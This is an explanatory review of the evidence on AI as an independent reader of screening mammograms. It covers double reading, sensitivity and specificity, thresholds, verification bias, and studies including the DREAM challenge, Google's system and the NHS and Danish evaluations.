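# Whether AI can serve as an independent reader in breast cancer screening

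## How screening mammograms are read and what roles AI could take

Breast cancer screening offers women without symptoms regular breast X-rays, called mammograms, to find cancers early, when treatment is more successful. In many countries, two people read every mammogram before the woman gets her result. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now assess the same images, and health services have to decide whether such a system could replace one or both of these readers, or should only check mammograms that humans have already called normal. Evidence for one of these roles does not automatically apply to the others.

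### Double reading and arbitration

Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women between 50 and 70 every three years, and older women can ask for an appointment (Warren, Venton and colleagues, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 2026). The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* recommend screening from 50 to 69, preferably every two years. They more tentatively suggest extending it down to 45 and up to 74.

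A standard examination produces four images, one from above and one from the side for each breast. A reader looks at them and either passes the woman as normal or *recalls* her for further tests. Most readers are radiologists, doctors who specialise in medical imaging, though in Britain specially trained radiographers read too. In *double reading*, two people each decide whether to recall the woman. Danish readers do this without seeing each other's decisions, whereas British systems let the second reader see the first reader's opinion, as de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) describe in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

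When the two readers disagree, the case goes to a further human decision called *arbitration*, or consensus in some countries. Either an experienced third reader or a small panel decides; the NHS's *Arbitration guidance* of 2016, since withdrawn, allowed both. Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, while others send every mammogram for which at least one reader recommends recall, including those where both do. This choice determines how often a human reviews what the AI has flagged.

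The European Commission conditionally recommends double reading over single reading. Its earlier *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) presents the evidence. For every 100,000 mammograms, double reading is estimated to find 37 more cancers, and 48 fewer cancers appear before the next screening, but 482 more women are recalled. Most of the underlying studies date from when mammograms were taken on film, so these figures are a rough guide to what a second human reader adds today.

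In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Solveig Hofvind, who heads Norway's screening programme, and Christoph Lee, a radiologist at the University of Washington, have argued that American women would benefit from "more sets of eyes", in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*. Because American practices have no second reader for AI to replace, it could assist the only reader, supply a second opinion, or replace the radiologist altogether.

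Elsewhere the pressure comes mainly from a shortage of staff. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of consultant radiologists at 32% and forecasts 40% by 2030. These figures cover all consultant radiologists and exclude radiographers who read mammograms, so they measure the screening workforce imperfectly. However, the College also lists breast radiology among the fields with high forecast retirements. The guidance *Implementing remote image reading in the NHS Breast Screening Programme* already allows units that cannot keep up to send mammograms to another unit for reading. In a survey of American practices covered by Imaging Technology News (2026), 79% said they were short of breast radiologists.

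A single reading takes an average of 33 to 48 seconds, according to the European Commission. Britain screens more than 2 million women a year, so at that pace reading each examination twice takes roughly 37,000 to 53,000 hours a year, not counting arbitration. The Commission's experts thought reading was probably a small part of the total cost of a screening programme. AI might mainly save the time of readers, who are hard to find.

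### Measures of accuracy

Take 10,000 women, of whom 100 have breast cancer. A reader recalls 400 women, and 70 of those have it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled | 70 | 330 | 400 |
| Passed as normal | 30 | 9,570 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom the reader passes as normal, here 9,570 out of 9,900, or about 96.7%. The *cancer detection rate* is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened, here 7, and the *recall rate* is 4%. The *positive predictive value* is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 17.5%.

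More than four in five of the recalled women are healthy, even though specificity is close to 97%. Cancer is rare in a screening population, so even a small percentage of the healthy women is many people. In this example, a change of one percentage point in sensitivity affects the result for one woman, while the same change in specificity affects it for 99.

The 30 missed cancers are found later. An *interval cancer* is diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, often because the woman has noticed a symptom. A *next-round cancer* is found at the next screening and may have been visible on the earlier mammogram. Some of these cancers were too small to see or had not yet formed at the earlier screening, so not all of them were readers' mistakes. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* cites reviews in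 which experts who knew where the tumour later appeared could see 20–25% of interval cancers on the previous images.

Sensitivity therefore depends on which cancers a study counts. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) counted cancers found at screening plus interval cancers over 24 months. Warren and colleagues followed women for 39 months, which includes the next screening round. Suppose longer follow-up in the example revealed 40 more cancers among women the reader had passed. The reader would then have found 70 of 140 cancers, so sensitivity would drop from 70% to 50% even though the reader's decisions were the same. Sensitivities from studies with different follow-up periods therefore can't be compared directly.

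Tests of AI on old mammograms also distort the comparison with human readers if researchers count only the cancers that screening found at the time. Those cancers were found because the two readers recalled the women, so the count strongly favours the readers. AI gets no credit for detecting a tumour that both of them overlooked.

A higher detection rate is not necessarily a benefit. Some cancers would never have harmed the woman in her lifetime, and finding one of them is *overdiagnosis*. She is then treated unnecessarily, and no one can tell from her mammogram that this has happened. This is one reason researchers also track interval cancers. If a new way of reading finds more cancers at screening and fewer women later develop interval cancers, at least some of the additional cancers found would probably have caused harm.

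### From images to a score

The AI systems are neural networks, programs that developers tune on many past mammograms with known outcomes until the output separates cancers from healthy breasts. Google's system, which Warren and colleagues tested, was trained on the mammograms of 76,142 women in Britain and the United States. It has three parts. The first estimates the likelihood of cancer for the whole examination from all four images together. The second draws boxes around suspicious areas in each image. The third combines these results to score each box, and the highest box score becomes the woman's score. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, the commercial product that Kühl and colleagues studied, similarly scores each image from 0 to 100 and uses the highest score.

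Neither system used a woman's earlier mammograms, which human readers check to see whether a suspicious area is new. Google's system also could not process mammograms of women with breast implants or examinations with more or fewer than four images. A service that used it as a reader would still need two people to read those mammograms.

To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set an *operating threshold*, the score above which a mammogram counts as suspicious. Lowering it catches more cancers but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. If the 70 cancers and 330 false alarms in the worked example came from an AI system, the same software with a lower threshold might give 75 cancers and 525 false alarms (75% sensitivity and 94.7% specificity). With a higher threshold, it might give 60 cancers and 190 false alarms (60% sensitivity and 98.1% specificity).

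Researchers often plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold and report the *area under the curve* (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The AUC is useful for comparing systems, but a clinic has to use one threshold, and two systems with the same AUC can have different sensitivities at the same false-alarm rate.

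There is no neutral way to choose the threshold. Kühl and colleagues tried one that matched the average sensitivity of the first human readers and another that matched their average specificity, which were 79.75 and 80.99 respectively. Google set a separate threshold for each screening centre, using 10,000 earlier cases from each and rules that balanced sensitivity, specificity and the number of arbitrations. Warren and colleagues then excluded the women in those cases from their study. This precaution matters because a threshold tested on the same mammograms used to set it will look better than it would in a clinic.

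### Six roles for AI

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review, found that cancer detection with AI was about level with ordinary double reading. It sorted the uses of AI into three families: annotating images for a human reader, determining how many humans will read them, and acting as a reader itself. The roles below divide these families more finely and are ordered by how much a programme hands over to the AI. Two questions apply to each role: who can still catch a cancer that the AI has missed, and who can still stop a false alarm before it leads to a recall?

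*Decision support* gives AI the least responsibility of the possible roles. The software shows marks or scores to a human reader, who alone decides. The reader can spot a cancer that the software left unmarked and can disregard a mark on healthy tissue. Under double reading, a second reader can do the same, and an arbitrator is added where the two disagree. These safeguards depend on readers keeping their own judgement rather than showing *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a machine whether or not it is right.

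An *additional reader* is an AI that checks the mammograms human readers have already called normal. When it flags one, a person looks again and can dismiss a false alarm. If the AI misses a cancer, nobody else is left to catch it, but the woman is no worse off than she would be without AI, since the human readers had missed it too. This arrangement adds to the human workload.

Under *triage*, the AI score determines how many radiologists read a mammogram. MASAI, a Swedish trial, used a scale from 1 to 10. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all others to one, who saw the AI's marks on those scoring 8 or 9, according to Sossavi and colleagues. If the AI wrongly gives a cancer a low score, one radiologist still reads the mammogram, instead of the two in ordinary double reading. A wrongly high score adds a second radiologist, and the two can decide that nothing is wrong.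 Ten Italian scientific societies have recommended using AI for this kind of allocation, as AuntMinnieEurope reported in *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*.

The next step is to let AI replace one of the two readers. It is then an *independent reader*, meaning that its own verdict counts as one of the readings the programme requires. If the AI misses a cancer, the human reader can still flag it, and the disagreement goes to arbitration. If both miss it, the woman gets a normal result. Cases that only the AI flags also go to arbitration, where a human can overrule a false alarm but can also overrule the AI when it is right. If the AI and the human reader both flag a healthy woman, her case is reviewed again only at centres that arbitrate every recall.

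The labour this saves depends on how often the AI and the human reader disagree. Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes five times as much reader time as a single reading. Replacing one reader then saves 100 readings for every 100 mammograms, but 20 extra arbitrations would cancel that saving. Some researchers have modelled a version that takes less reader time, in which a flag from either the AI or the human leads straight to recall. The human can still catch cancers the AI misses, but no one can prevent the recalls caused by its false alarms.

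A programme could go further and make AI the *sole reader of low-risk mammograms*. Women whose mammograms score below a cut-off get a normal result without any human having seen the images, and people read the rest. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reported on a prospective study of such a workflow. If the AI misses a cancer in the low-scoring group, nobody can catch it until it causes symptoms or shows up at the next screening. A human reader still checks false alarms above the cut-off, unless the programme adds a second, higher threshold above which the software orders a recall by itself. In that case, the first people who can discover the error are the doctors doing the follow-up tests, and by then the woman has already had the worry of a recall.

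If AI were the *sole reader of all mammograms*, no human would check the mammograms it cleared or the ones it flagged. Cancers it missed would appear as interval cancers or be found at the next screening round, and its false alarms would be resolved only at the follow-up examination. Researchers often test AI in this role to compare it with a radiologist, but Sossavi and colleagues excluded such comparisons from their pooled analysis because they do not match any existing clinical practice.

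The word "standalone" causes confusion. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig et al., 2022) uses it for AI that makes all of one radiologist's decisions while another person keeps reading. Below, *standalone AI* means AI that reads with no human alongside it, in a study or in a clinic, and an *independent reader* is AI that takes the place of one of two readers.

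### How studies compare AI with human reading

Most comparisons in this field are designed to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers fix in advance. Even the worst difference that is plausible given the data has to fall within that margin. Warren and colleagues allowed five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. In the worked example, a loss of five points in sensitivity means five more missed cancers, while a loss of five points in specificity means 495 more healthy women recalled, raising false alarms from 330 to 825. Few screening services would regard that as equivalent, and Warren and colleagues suggest that future studies consider separate margins for the two measures.

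In a *paired study*, researchers apply both methods to the same mammograms instead of randomly allocating women to one method or the other. Each woman serves as her own comparison, which removes chance differences between groups, so researchers need fewer participants. But when the study uses old records, no woman was recalled because the AI flagged her, so a cancer that further tests would have found may go uncounted. When the study runs in a working clinic and a flag from either method can lead to recall, both methods share the same later outcomes, so researchers cannot use the number of interval cancers to tell which method served women better.

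A *randomised trial* assigns women by chance to one way of reading or the other. The two groups should then be alike in everything else, so researchers can compare their outcomes over the following years, including interval cancers. Because cancer is rare, such a trial needs tens of thousands of women. Its results also apply only to the AI role it tests. MASAI was randomised, but it combined triage with decision support and left every recall decision to radiologists, so it compared two ways of organising human readers and did not test AI as an independent reader.

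## Early accuracy studies that found AI worse than radiologists

Long before neural networks, radiologists had computer-aided detection, an early form of decision support introduced for mammography in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* that it has not made radiologists' readings more accurate, citing evaluations by Fenton and colleagues in 2007 and Lehman and colleagues in 2015.

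Neural networks revived interest in AI, and medical journals soon published opinion pieces predicting that it would replace radiologists. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, commissioned a review of the evidence, *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021). The review found that researchers had compared 36 AI systems with the decisions radiologists had made in clinics, and 34 of the 36 (94%) were less accurate than a single radiologist. None was as accurate as two or more radiologists deciding together.

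### How the review selected its evidence

Freeman and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2010 and May 2021. They found 4,016 records, read 464 papers in full and kept 12 studies, covering 131,822 women. To be included, a study had to test the AI on mammograms from different screening centres than those that had supplied its training images. Testing on later mammograms from the same centre was not enough. *Use of artificial intelligence for mammographic image analysis in breast cancer screening* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2022), their longer report for the committee, explains that British women attend screening for 20 years, so later mammograms from the same centre may show the same women on the same machines.

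They also rejected studies that gave only an AUC, and they ignored simulations, in which researchers combine AI scores with past human decisions and assume how an arbitrator would have settled the disagreements. The main results in the original papers often came from these simulations, which often put AI's accuracy higher than direct measurements did.

Because the review excluded simulations, it found no studies in which AI replaced one of two readers, with arbitration included. The included studies tested AI alone (five studies), for triage (four) and as decision support (three). The review's famous comparison therefore sets standalone AI against one radiologist or a pair. AI serving as an independent reader would not need to be as accurate as the pair, because a human would still read every mammogram too. But matching one radiologist would not be enough to show that AI works in this role,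 because the result also depends on whether the AI and the human reader miss the same cancers, and on the arbitrator's decisions.

The triage studies gave mixed results. In three of them, setting aside the lowest-scoring mammograms would have spared radiologists 53%, 45% and 50% of the reading, but missed 10%, 4% and 0%, respectively, of the cancers that radiologists had found. A fourth study, from Córdoba in Spain, was the only one of the 12 to fix its threshold in advance. It set aside 72% of mammograms, which included 13 of the 113 cancers. Radiologists had found only two of those 13 at screening, and the other 11 were interval cancers. Two of the other studies had not followed up the women whom radiologists had cleared, so they could not have counted interval cancers.

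### The DREAM competition

Three of the five studies that tested AI on its own compared it with radiologists' real decisions. Together, these three covered 79,910 women, 1,878 of whom had a cancer found at screening or within the next 12 months. The largest by far was the Digital Mammography DREAM Challenge, a competition described by Schaffter and colleagues. It ran from 2016 to 2017 and drew more than 1,100 people in 126 teams from 44 countries. Of those teams, 31 submitted a system for final scoring.

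Entrants submitted their software without seeing the mammograms, and the organisers trained and tested it behind a firewall. This kept the images private and made it hard to tune a system to the test. The training images came from Kaiser Permanente Washington, an American health care provider, which supplied examinations of 85,580 women. The organisers held back 30% of these for the final scoring. A second test set, which no entrant trained on, covered 68,008 women from Stockholm, 780 of whom were diagnosed with cancer within a year of screening.

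For each comparison, the organisers set the AI's threshold so that it found the same share of cancers as the radiologists, and the table gives the resulting specificity. After the contest, eight leading teams kept refining their systems together. The "combined" column is an average of their scores, weighted by a statistical model.

| Comparison | Sensitivity (equal for all) | Best single entry | Eight systems combined | Radiologists |
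|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Washington, one radiologist | 85.9% | 66.3% | 76.1% | 90.5% |
| Stockholm, first reader | 77.1% | 88.0% | 92.5% | 96.7% |
| Stockholm, consensus of two readers | 83.9% | 81.2% | – | 98.5% |

Out of 1,000 healthy women in Stockholm, the best entry would have flagged 120 and the first human reader 33. In the comparison with the consensus decision, the entry would have flagged 188 and the consensus 15. The AI did worse even though the organisers chose its threshold knowing which women had cancer, which should have helped it.

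The organisers ran a second contest in which the software also received each woman's earlier mammograms and clinical details. The best AUC rose only from 0.855 to 0.858. Schaffter and colleagues found this surprising and suspect that the teams had not made full use of the older images. The labels may also have limited the teams' results, because they recorded whether a woman had cancer but not where the tumour was. Teams that used outside images with the tumours marked did better.

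The organisers then added the radiologist's decision to the combined system. At the Stockholm first reader's sensitivity, specificity rose from 96.7% to 98.5%. This matched the specificity of two readers in consensus, but the two readers found 83.9% of the cancers, while the human-machine combination found only 77.1% at this setting. When the organisers added AI to the consensus decision instead, specificity did not improve (98.1% with AI against 98.5% without), perhaps because they had trained the formula on the decisions of single American radiologists. They concluded that AI had more to offer as a second reader in countries that use single reading, such as the United States. The combined results were calculated from old records and no radiologist saw an AI score, so Freeman and colleagues left them out of their count.

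### Three commercial systems in Sweden

The competition tested prototypes, but Salim and colleagues (2020), whose study Freeman and colleagues summarise, tested three products already on sale. They used mammograms from 8,805 Swedish women, 8.4% of whom had cancer within 12 months, and weighted the results to resemble an ordinary screening population. Unlike the competition, they held specificity at roughly the first reader's level and compared sensitivity.

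| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI-1 | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| AI-2 | 67.0% | 96.6% |
| AI-3 | 67.4% | 96.7% |
| First radiologist | 77.4% | 96.6% |
| Second radiologist | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Consensus | 85.0% | 98.5% |

The best product found more cancers than the first radiologist, by a margin that chance would rarely produce. It performed about as well as the second radiologist, who raised slightly fewer false alarms. Consensus reading had higher sensitivity and specificity than the product. The 3.1-point difference in sensitivity could have been due to chance (P = 0.11), but the difference in specificity was too large for that. The product raised 34 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 15 for consensus reading.

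The other two products missed about a third of the cancers. Salim and colleagues did not reveal which product was which, so a hospital choosing between the three in 2020 could not have used the paper to tell the one that was as good as a radiologist from the two that were clearly worse. Freeman and colleagues complain that anonymous results are useless to the people who have to make such decisions.

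This was also the only one of the three studies to report what kinds of cancer the AI found. AI-1 detected 78.4% of invasive cancers at stage 2 or higher, compared with 68.1% for each radiologist and 58.3% and 60.8% for the other two AI products. AI-1 detected fewer cases of ductal carcinoma in situ than the radiologists did (83.5% against 89.4%). In this type, which is the one most often linked to overdiagnosis, the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts. AI-1's pattern is favourable, but it comes from a single system in a single cohort and may not be reliable.

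### Google's study in *Nature*

Google's *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek et al., 2020) attracted the most optimistic claims. It presented a system "capable of surpassing human experts in breast cancer prediction". The researchers tested the system on a British dataset that resembled the screening population and an American one with extra cancer cases. False positives fell by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 points in the British data.

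Freeman and colleagues counted only American results because they found no British test set from centres outside the training data. These results cover 3,097 women at one centre, 22.2% of whom had cancer within 27 months. The AI had higher sensitivity than the original radiologists (56.2% against 48.1%) and higher specificity (84.3% against 80.8%).

The AI had higher sensitivity and specificity than the radiologist, but the radiologist's results were poor. The long follow-up explains some of the low sensitivity, but not the specificity of 80.8%, compared with 90.5% for the Washington radiologists in the DREAM competition. The reviewers could not tell whether this centre had unusually difficult cases or less skilled readers. Either way, outperforming a single American radiologist with 80.8% specificity is poor evidence of how the AI would compare in a European programme where the first reader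 alone reaches nearly 97%.

### Where the 36 systems came from

Freeman and colleagues do not list the 36 systems, but the systems in the studies add up to 36: 31 competition entries, a combined system built from eight of those entries, three commercial products and Google's system. By this count, the two that beat a single radiologist were Google's and AI-1.

| Source | Systems | Less accurate than one radiologist |
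|---|---:|---:|
| DREAM competition entries | 31 | 31 |
| Combination of eight DREAM systems | 1 | 1 |
| Commercial products in Sweden | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 1 | 0 |

Almost nine-tenths of the systems came from one contest that ended in 2017. The 31 entries had a median AUC of 0.611, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Schaffter and colleagues ran only the best 20 on the Swedish mammograms, although the review describes all 31 as tested there. Excluding the contest entries changes the result, because two of the four remaining systems did better than a single radiologist and two did worse.

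The 94% figure is a poor guide to the systems a hospital could have bought, although it is a fair count of those researchers had tested. The total of 79,910 women also counts some of them more than once, because the commercial comparison drew on much the same Stockholm population as the competition.

The finding about consensus reading is more reliable. Even the best contest entry and the best product fell short of consensus reading, so the result doesn't depend on how many weak entries a contest attracted. However, it applies only to the Swedish data, because the American radiologists in Google's study read alone and there was no consensus to compare with.

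### Why small studies with many cancers mislead

AI did better in five smaller studies, with 1,086 women in all. It read alone in two of them and assisted radiologists in three. All five used *enriched* test sets, to which researchers add cancers so that a few hundred mammograms are enough to measure sensitivity. Of the 1,086 women, 520 had cancer, compared with about ten who would have had it in ordinary screening.

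Lotter and colleagues (2021) tested a system from the company DeepHealth on images from 285 women, 131 of them with cancer. Five American radiologists read the same images for the experiment. At the radiologists' average sensitivity of 82%, the AI's specificity was 90.9%, compared with 66.9% for the radiologists.

In that test set the AI flagged 121 women, of whom 107 (88%) had cancer. With the same sensitivity and specificity among 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, it would flag 82 with cancer and about 900 without, so only 8% of the flagged women would have the disease. Enriching a test set with cancers makes false alarms a smaller share of the flagged cases than they would be where cancer is rarer, although it does not in itself alter sensitivity or specificity.

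The radiologists' specificity of 66.9% would mean recalling a third of healthy women, which no screening programme would tolerate, so radiologists evidently do not read this way at work. Freeman and colleagues call this difference between reading in an experiment and reading in a clinic the *laboratory effect*. In an experiment, no woman suffers from a needless recall, and readers may soon notice that cancers are common. An AI system with a fixed threshold does not adjust to these conditions, so the experiment can make it look better than radiologists who would have done well in their own clinics.

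The choice of cases can bias the comparison further. In two of the decision-support studies, a radiologist had removed images with obvious signs of cancer. In a third, all the cancers came from mammograms that radiologists had originally read as normal. Unaided readers found 51% of those cancers and readers with AI found 62%, a gain of 11 percentage points, compared with about three in the other two studies. The third study shows that software can point out overlooked tumours, but because radiologists had missed all of its cancers the first time, it cannot show how often the software would do so in routine screening.

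The larger studies by Google and by Salim and colleagues were also enriched, but this did less harm because they included all the available cancers and a random sample of healthy women, then gave the healthy women more weight in the calculation. They also compared AI with decisions that radiologists had made at work. Another weakness of the laboratory studies was their small size. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) compared AI with nine Dutch radiologists on 199 examinations and found a sensitivity of 80% for AI and 77% for the radiologists. The true difference could plausibly have been anything from 6 percentage points in the radiologists' favour to almost 13 in the AI's.

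### What has dated and what still applies

Freeman and colleagues concluded that the AI software of the day was "not sufficiently specific to replace radiologist double reading". They warned that systems change so quickly that an assessment may be out of date by the time it is published, so the DREAM results are not a sound basis for predicting how a product sold in 2026 will perform. The review mentioned one much larger study, then unpublished, in which AI found more cancers than the first reader but had lower specificity. Sharma, Ng and colleagues later published that study, which covered 275,900 mammograms, as *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023).

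Their main complaint was that no study was prospective or randomised, and none had followed what happens when a clinic uses AI to decide which women to recall. This description of the field is also out of date. Two randomised trials were under way at the time. One was MASAI, and the other offered MRI scans to women whose mammograms had been read as normal but whom AI ranked as most likely to have a missed cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's move from proof of concept to randomised evaluation within a decade.

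The reasoning behind the complaint still applies to any study of old records. Nobody investigated the women whom only the AI flagged, so if one of them had a slow-growing cancer that surfaced after the study's follow-up ended, the AI's flag counted as a false alarm. This bias makes AI look less accurate than it is, but it cannot explain the competition entries' poor results. The best of them raised 87 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women than the first Swedish reader, while only about 11 women in 1,000 had a diagnosed cancer. Where AI and radiologists are nearly equal, a few uncounted cancers could change which appears more accurate.

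Researchers also still need to fix the threshold before the test, name the product, and check it on the machines a programme uses. Of the nine studies that gave AI its own threshold, only the one from Córdoba set it beforehand. In 2021 the reviewers asked for evidence on how much the type of machine matters, and it now seems to matter a good deal. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports this finding from the Swiss screening programme in St Gallen in 2022 and 2023.

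Freeman and colleagues also asked how radiologists and arbitrators would behave if AI replaced one reader. A radiologist who knows that the other reader is software may become more or less careful, and an arbitrator may trust a flag from software less than one from a colleague. They found no data from practice on either effect, and accuracy figures for AI reading alone cannot show how people would respond to it.

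## Large studies of past screening records

Screening archives allow a more realistic test of how a commercial AI system would perform on ordinary screening mammograms, compared with readers doing their normal work. Neither the DREAM competition nor the small laboratory studies could show this. Researchers take all the mammograms from a region over several years, or a large random sample, run the AI on these images and compare its results with the decisions readers recorded at the time. Screening databases and cancer registries show which women turned out to have cancer. Cancer is as rare in these records as in routine screening, and the readers were not working under study conditions, which could have influenced their decisions.

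Researchers use the records to compare the AI directly with a single reader. They also use them to simulate replacing one of the two original readers with the AI, a kind of simulation that Freeman and colleagues left out of their review.

### The NHS study of Google's system

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services: Cornwall, Leicester, Oxford and two in London. Google staff and NHS specialists worked together on the study, with public funding. The aim was to show that the system is accurate and safe enough to be an independent reader in the NHS programme, according to the study's entry in the ISRCTN public registry, *Artificial intelligence in mammography study* (2022).

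The researchers drew 25,000 women aged 50 to 70 from each service, most of them screened in 2015 or 2016. They excluded those with breast implants, non-standard images or no adequate follow-up. They counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months, 2,001 in total: 876 found at the original screening, 336 interval cancers and 789 next-round cancers. Because local databases miss some interval cancers, the researchers added known cases until the rate in each service's sample matched the officially reported rate. They also replaced most women who had no later mammogram with women who did, so the sample over-represents regular attenders.

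| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recall rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Google's system | 54.1% | 94.3% | 9.33 | 6.5% |
| First reader | 43.7% | 95.2% | 7.54 | 5.5% |

The AI flagged about 208 more women with cancer than the first readers did, and roughly 1,000 more women without it. The gain in sensitivity was very unlikely to be due to chance. Specificity fell by 0.9 percentage points, well within the five-point margin the researchers had set in advance, so they called the AI non-inferior on that measure.

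Warren and colleagues used the same margin, and it is just as generous here, since first readers wrongly flagged only 4.8% of healthy women. Kelly and colleagues, however, consider it strict by the standards of earlier research. The AI passed the same test against the services' final decisions after arbitration, in which the services recalled 4.0% of women and found 8.03 cancers per 1,000. The AI's recall rate of 6.5% would have meant about 2,900 more recalls in this sample.

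### Results by type of woman, cancer and machine

The AI did best on the 16,104 women attending for the first time. First readers recalled 11.8% of them, the services recalled 8.5% after a final decision, and the AI recalled 7.1%. The AI also found slightly more cancers than the first readers (10.0 against 9.19 per 1,000), although that difference could be due to chance. Among women who had been screened before, the AI found the most cancers but also had the highest recall rate. Human readers, unlike Google's system, use a woman's earlier mammograms, which don't exist at a first screening. This is a likely reason for the difference between the two groups.

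Most of the additional cancers were not of the kind associated with overdiagnosis. For invasive cancers, the AI's sensitivity was 54% and the first reader's was 43%. For low- and intermediate-grade cancers still confined to the ducts, the figures were 53% and 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues found no consistent disadvantage by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density, but some groups were too small to support a firm conclusion. The AI failed the non-inferiority test for sensitivity in women of mixed ethnicity, but this group had only 21 cancers, and the shortfall of 4.8 points was a difference of one cancer. It also failed in the most deprived tenth of areas because the estimate was so uncertain, although its measured sensitivity there was seven points higher than the first reader's. The researchers calculate that a proper test needs 150 to 200 screen-detected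 cancers in each group, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examinations.

The type of machine made a clearer difference. The AI recalled 6.3% of women screened on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those screened on a newer one. Only 4,692 women had been screened on the newer machine, so the overall result is weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a service that has replaced its equipment. The system needed new thresholds when researchers later ran it live in London.

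### Verification bias

The sensitivities of 43.7% and 54.1% look low mainly because of the 39-month follow-up. The table combines the percentages that Kelly and colleagues report for each group of cancers, to show how much the AI's sensitivity depends on which groups are included.

| Cancers counted | Total | Flagged by the AI | Sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Found at the original screening | 876 | about 800 | 91.3% |
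| The same, plus interval cancers | 1,212 | about 884 | about 73% |
| The same, plus next-round cancers | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54.1% |

These differences come from *verification bias*. Only women whom human readers recalled had further tests at the time, so nobody examined the women whom the AI alone would have recalled. The bias can favour either the AI or the human readers, depending on which cancers a study counts.

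Counting only cancers found at the original screening favours the human readers, because double reading then scores 100% by definition. It also makes the AI's figure of 91.3% look high, because it leaves out the cancers that were hardest to see.

Interval cancers bias the comparison in the AI's favour instead, because the human readers had by definition failed to flag almost all of them. Google's system flagged 25.0% of them. In the British and Hungarian cohort studied by Sharma and colleagues, another AI system flagged 29.8% of interval cancers, while the first readers flagged 7.0%. A different radiologist reading the same mammograms would also have caught some of these cancers, so the gap doesn't mean the AI is four times as good as a person at seeing them.

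Counting all the cancers together partly offsets these two distortions, but others remain. If a tumour surfaces only after follow-up ends, the study counts a correct AI flag as a false alarm. The study also counts a success whenever the AI flags a woman who later develops cancer, even if the software marked the wrong spot or the tumour was still too small for any test to find, which makes the AI look better than it is. Longer follow-up reduces the first error but increases the second.

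Kelly and colleagues checked part of this using records from two of the services, where staff had marked the tumours' locations. Of the interval cancers that the AI flagged, it had marked the correct breast in 88.0% and the tumour itself in 58.1%. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7% and 53.1%. So perhaps 155 of the roughly 282 later cancers credited to the AI had a mark in the right place. For these to be detected earlier, an arbitrator would still have had to agree with the AI, and the follow-up tests would have had to find the cancer.

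A smaller Australian study shows how the choice of which cancers to count can reverse a ranking. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* (Waugh, Evans and colleagues, 2023) used the first screening mammograms of women who attended a Melbourne service in 2017. It compared the radiologists' recalls with the top score of Transpara, a commercial system that grades mammograms from 1 to 10. Of the 67 cancers found at that screening, the radiologists had recalled 100% and the AI gave its top score to 94%. A second comparison counted only invasive cancers and added later ones that had been at least faintly visible in 2017, which by coincidence also came to 67. The radiologists had found 80.6% of these and the AI 88.1%, a difference that could be chance.

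Three experienced radiologists judged which later cancers had been visible at screening, looking first without the AI's marks. They concluded that readers had plainly missed five of the 12 interval cancers. The AI had given its top score to all five, and to none of the three with no visible sign. These numbers are very small, but the method avoids crediting the AI for tumours that nobody could have seen.

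Researchers can also check whether the AI's false alarms were really false. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a Norwegian study, selected high-scoring mammograms that both radiologists had read as normal and that were followed by two more normal screening rounds. A hidden cancer is unlikely after so many years without a diagnosis.

### AI alone in other countries

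Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, ran Transpara on 257,671 mammograms taken in the Region of Southern Denmark between 2014 and 2018. They counted cancers found at screening or within the next two years. On this count, the AI did worse than first readers at either of two thresholds. When they set the threshold to match the first readers' sensitivity of 63.7%, the AI recalled 48% more women. When they matched specificity instead, it found 58.6% of the cancers.

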